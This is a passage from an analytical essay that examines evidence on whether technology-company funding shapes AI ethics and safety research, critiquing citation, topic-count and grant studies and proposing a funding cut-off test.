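Abdalla and Abdalla also searched the journals Nature and Science for commentary published after 2015 that mentioned machine learning together with fairness, bias, ethics, racism or disparity, and found 17 pieces on AI's effects on society. Ten of the 17 (59%) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to Big Tech. Under this measure, pieces with many authors were more likely to count. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, describe the 59% as a share of papers in "top AI journals", which is misleading because the sample was 17 commentaries in two general science journals.

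Later work suggests that company money is just as common elsewhere in AI. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Mohamed Abdalla and six co-authors looked up people who had published at ACL's 2022 conference on language technology. Of the professors with information online, 66% had received industry funding, and 74% of the students had won an industry scholarship or interned at a company. Few of these people specialise in ethics, so a panel of AI experts with no company ties will be hard to fill on any subject.

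### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla used the tobacco industry as a guide to what to look for. In 1954 cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those protecting public health. By 1986 their research council claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

They identified four aims in this history: to look responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to influence what scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics. They then looked for technology companies doing similar things. They compared the Frank Statement with Mark Zuckerberg's apology to Congress in 2018, and the tobacco grants with projects such as Amazon's programme with the NSF.

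Medical journals had peer review throughout the tobacco industry's campaign, so the comparison with tobacco is a good reason to doubt that peer review will protect AI research. It is much weaker evidence of what technology companies intend. Lawsuits revealed that the tobacco industry's lawyers refused to fund proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, but nothing so explicit seems to have come to light about a technology company's grants for AI ethics.

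Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged limits to their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. They accepted that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that a death from smoking is easier to point to than damage to democracy from a recommendation algorithm. Technology companies also often supply tools that someone else uses harmfully, as when the police buy face recognition. Researchers can hardly study these systems without the companies' cooperation, so even the most critical researchers may need some tie to the companies.

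"The Grey Hoodie Project" also admits that tobacco was chosen partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. Well-meaning academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research, and the comparison made them take the idea more seriously. It probably also helped the paper find readers, but a gut reaction to cigarettes is not evidence about Google.

Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had interned at Google and that the Vector Institute, one of his funders, got about a third of its budget from industry. He has a tie to Big Tech himself under the definition used for the 97% figure, yet he wrote one of the harshest papers on the subject.

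### What company and university researchers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) measured research topics directly, which grant counts do not. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, a category that includes bias and privacy and so covers much of AI ethics too.

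They found that company researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, and studied bias less. University researchers kept studying bias, and by the end of the period they were almost alone in doing so. Still, safety as a whole made up a larger share of companies' generative AI papers (16%) than of universities' (12%).

These results depend on how the team sorted the papers. They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "benchmarking", which removed about half of the papers. An OpenAI language model then judged whether each remaining paper belonged, and assigned those that did to one of eight categories. The team give the model's name inconsistently, and they don't report checking its decisions by hand, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did in their comparison of ethics and safety papers.

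The rule of one category per paper could also exaggerate the decline in work on bias. A company's paper on training a model to stop repeating stereotypes could go under either alignment or bias. Strauss and colleagues noticed a similar problem when some papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, ended up under alignment. They also left out system cards, the reports companies publish about new models, so they did not count any bias tests that appeared only there.

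Strauss and colleagues' most quoted result is that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. For university papers, it was 6%. Both are shares of all the generative AI papers, not only those on safety, and come from a separate keyword search. The table's percentages are the team's counts divided by their totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. These totals are lower than the number of papers collected because a company with two of a paper's four authors gets credit for half a paper.

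| Area | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Errors and hallucinations | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, addiction and similar | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
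| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Universities and companies neglected most of these subjects about equally, and the gap between them comes mainly from medicine and misinformation. In the other six areas together, companies devoted slightly more of their output to them (3.5% against 3.2%), largely because they were twice as likely to study errors and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Companies have a reason to study these because customers complain about them.

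The keywords certainly missed some papers. The search terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about diagnosing patients might not count. But this would affect both groups, and many papers would have to be missing for 6% to become a serious research effort. If professors with academic freedom also avoid these subjects, company managers can't be the whole explanation. Another explanation, from Strauss and colleagues, is that outsiders cannot see how people use the models. That would hold back university researchers even if no company had ever given them a grant.

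Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic risks. Their data can't separate the two, or rule out that alignment became a more productive subject as models improved. Chesterman and Loy nevertheless cite the same contrast between pre-deployment work and bias as evidence of "an impact on the focus of investigation". The contrast is good evidence that company employees and academics study different things, but a company can't tell a professor who accepts its grant what to work on, as it can its employees. Strauss and colleagues did not separate academics with company money from those without it, so their results provide very little evidence about how grants affect research.

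They work for the AI Disclosures Project, and their funding came from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. They conclude that companies should disclose more data. Their counts may be sound, but a foundation that wants more disclosure would naturally choose to support such a group, just as in industrial selection a company funds researchers whose work already favors its interests.

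### Papers that acknowledge company money

Gnewuch and colleagues sorted about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences up to 2022 by the funders named in their acknowledgements. They took the funding data from Scopus, a database of academic publications. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers, and roughly two-fifths named no funder.

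The team counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, so both Google and a small start-up would qualify, even though the title refers to Big Tech. One person classified the main funders by hand, and software matched the rest by name.

The 9% is a lower bound because authors forget to mention funders and Scopus makes mistakes in recording them. A professor may not thank a company for an unrestricted gift that paid for a student two years earlier. Free computing and access to models may also go unmentioned. A paper written entirely by Google employees may acknowledge no funder, because their salaries are not grants, and so be counted as unfunded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues showed how large the gap can be by comparing public records with journal editors' CVs, but their figure of 14% counts years of funding for individual people, so it isn't suitable for scaling up a share of papers.

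The fall after 2020 seems to be real. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences up to 2024 and finds that papers with at least one industry author have also declined since peaking in 2018–2021. This doesn't necessarily mean that companies have less influence. Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep drop in publications from Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2024, and suggested that the company may be withholding more of its research for competitive reasons.

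Gnewuch and colleagues found that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages are hard to compare directly because the threshold for "highly cited" differed between groups. The team calculated each group's h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each, and divided it by the number of papers in the group. An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, a paper with other funding needed 893, and an unfunded paper needed 380.

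This method also favours small groups. If ten papers have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 citations, six have at least five citations but only five have at least six, so the h-index is 5, or 50% of the papers. A group of 20 papers, with two at each of those levels, is equally well cited, but its h-index is 7, or 35% of the papers. The industry-funded group had 4,801 papers and the group with other funding had 25,190, so some of the gap between 12% and 4% comes from the difference in group size.

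The medians are a fairer comparison. The median was 86 citations for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. The difference is still large, but funding explains little of the variation between individual papers. The team report a correlation of 0.133 and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance, but the usual method is to square the correlation, which gives about 1.8%.

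Even a fair citation count would not show who sets the research agenda. Meta's researchers wrote a heavily cited paper about PyTorch, a free tool for building AI systems. Someone who uses PyTorch to study racial bias in hiring may cite that paper without taking any research questions from Meta. Researchers also cite work to criticize it. Companies may also fund people who were already well known and would have been cited anyway.

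Gnewuch and colleagues also call industry-funded research insular because it cites other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average across the funding groups, but papers in the other two groups favoured their own group even more strongly. The study's closest measure of topics is the range of academic fields that papers cite. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations from industry-funded papers, 75% from papers with other funding and 72% from unfunded ones. This suggests that industry-funded papers draw on a slightly narrower range of fields, but categories such as computer vision and linguistics are too broad to separate a paper on bias from one on alignment. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, which was missing from the database, and the specialist ethics conferences FAccT and AIES.

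### Topics that changed with the money, or alongside it

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including FAccT and AIES, by their main subject. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 to about 1,300 in 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it a central subject.

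Silva and Oduro attribute the rise of safety partly to "political and monetary influence", but they did not collect data on funding. Spending on safety research grew quickly in those years, but so did the abilities of the models, which gave people more reason to worry about them and better systems to run experiments on. A researcher with no grant might have moved into safety in 2023 after trying ChatGPT. This makes before-and-after comparisons of funded researchers unreliable, because a grantee who wrote more safety papers in 2025 than in 2020 might have shifted with the rest of the field even without the grant.

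The study of social media by Bak-Coleman and colleagues comes closest to connecting company money with topics, because it recorded both for the same papers. Of 295 papers in leading journals, 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Roughly half of the papers on mental health, political behaviour and social networks had such ties, as would be expected if ties were unrelated to topic. But ties were more common in research on the sharing of misinformation and rarer in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

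Critics of the companies would predict this pattern, but it appears in only two of the five areas. It could arise because companies pick researchers who are already sympathetic to them or because they change researchers' priorities. Longer grants with fewer conditions would help if companies are changing priorities, but if they are picking sympathetic researchers, the remedy is to have someone else choose.

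### Evidence of cause from other fields

No published study appears to track which topics AI researchers choose after receiving a company grant. Other fields have better evidence, mostly about government money. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites three studies, the latest from 2026, which suggest that grants for a set topic can temporarily draw researchers away from their usual subjects.

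One of the three is *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019) by Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School. Myers studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), each offering about $2–3 million for research on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Those limits have nothing to do with a scientist's interests, so any later difference between winners and losers should come from the grant.

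The winners moved towards the NIH's topic, but the effect faded after four to five years. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers concludes that even small changes of direction require a lot of money. He estimated that a scientist would want about $4 million to make a new project 30% different from earlier work. Scientists were also much more likely to answer a call close to what they already did, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. This suggests that calls for proposals work more by attracting scientists whose work already fits than by changing what others study.

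At the price Myers estimated, the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015 would have paid for fewer than two such changes. Switching probably costs AI researchers much less, because many of them need a computer and some data rather than a biologist's specialised laboratory. Open Philanthropy estimated that nine of the institute's 37 projects looked promising and would probably not have happened without the grants, which also suggests a lower price. Myers studied established scientists, but a doctoral student who has not yet chosen a subject does not have to switch, so a fellowship could have a lasting effect for a fraction of the cost.

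Researchers can also change topics because they fear losing money. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied what economists did after US agencies began screening grants for words such as "equity" and "climate crisis" in early 2025. They collected 28,081 working papers, which economists post long before journal publication, so changes show up quickly. They compared universities that relied heavily on federal research money with those that relied on it less.

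The comparison subtracts the change at other universities from the change at those dependent on federal money. In a made-up example, the share of papers using the flagged words falls from 20% to 17% at the dependent universities and from 20% to 19.5% at the others. The half-point fall probably reflects something that affected all the universities, so the other 2.5 points are attributed to dependence on federal money. Rohner and colleagues did find this 2.5-point difference for papers that used flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment.

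About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned one of these subjects, so the change went beyond wording. The decline also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which points to self-censorship by people who had no grant to lose at the time. The result is somewhat fragile, because the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the team classified authors by their own university instead of by their whole group of co-authors.

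This is the best evidence so far for the kind of caution that Facebook's right to stop paying could have caused in Munich. However, it concerns a government that was openly cancelling grants and had cancelled or suspended nearly 2,000 NSF grants by January 2026. A company that has never withdrawn a grant over an unwelcome paper would presumably frighten people less.

### A test for company grants in AI

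The most convincing test would use a funding cut-off. Suppose a laboratory's reviewers score proposals out of 100 and the laboratory funds most that score 80 or more. Applicants who scored 79 and 81 should be very similar on average, because such a small difference is mostly luck. If those just above the cut-off later write more papers on the laboratory's favoured topic than those just below it, the grant is the likely reason. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would not work, since the winners may have been more interested in the topic to begin with.

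Real cut-offs are rarely exact, because some winners decline and some applicants below the line get leftover money. Suppose 80% of the people just above the line received a grant and 20% of those just below it did. Five years later, 46% of the people above the line mainly study the laboratory's topic, compared with 40% of those below. That six-point gap comes from a 60-point difference in the chance of a grant, so the estimated effect of a grant is 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 percentage points. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) describes using this method, called fuzzy regression discontinuity, to study the careers of real grant applicants, but not their topics.

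The main difficulty is finding enough applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a study would need more than 1,000 applicants on each side of the funding cut-off. The Future of Life Institute had about 300 applicants in 2015, and few of them can have been close to the cut-off. Measuring how far each person's papers moved towards the topic, instead of sorting people into two groups, would reduce the number required, but a study would probably still have to combine many funding calls from several funders.

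The method would also miss anyone who changed plans before applying. If a call persuades 200 people to rewrite their research plans and all of them carry out the new plans, with or without the money, the winners and losers will look the same even though the call had a large effect. To detect this, a study could use Rohner and colleagues' approach and check whether, when a company suddenly opens or closes a large programme, researchers in the areas it covers change course more than similar researchers who could never have applied.

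Either study would need a list of unsuccessful applicants, which funders rarely publish. The NIH helped Myers assemble his data on applicants, and a laboratory could similarly share its list and the reviewers' scores with an independent team in confidence. The NSF should have reviewers' ratings for its programme with Amazon. Those would be a good place to start because Amazon had no part in them, but the programme's 34 awards are too few to settle the question alone.
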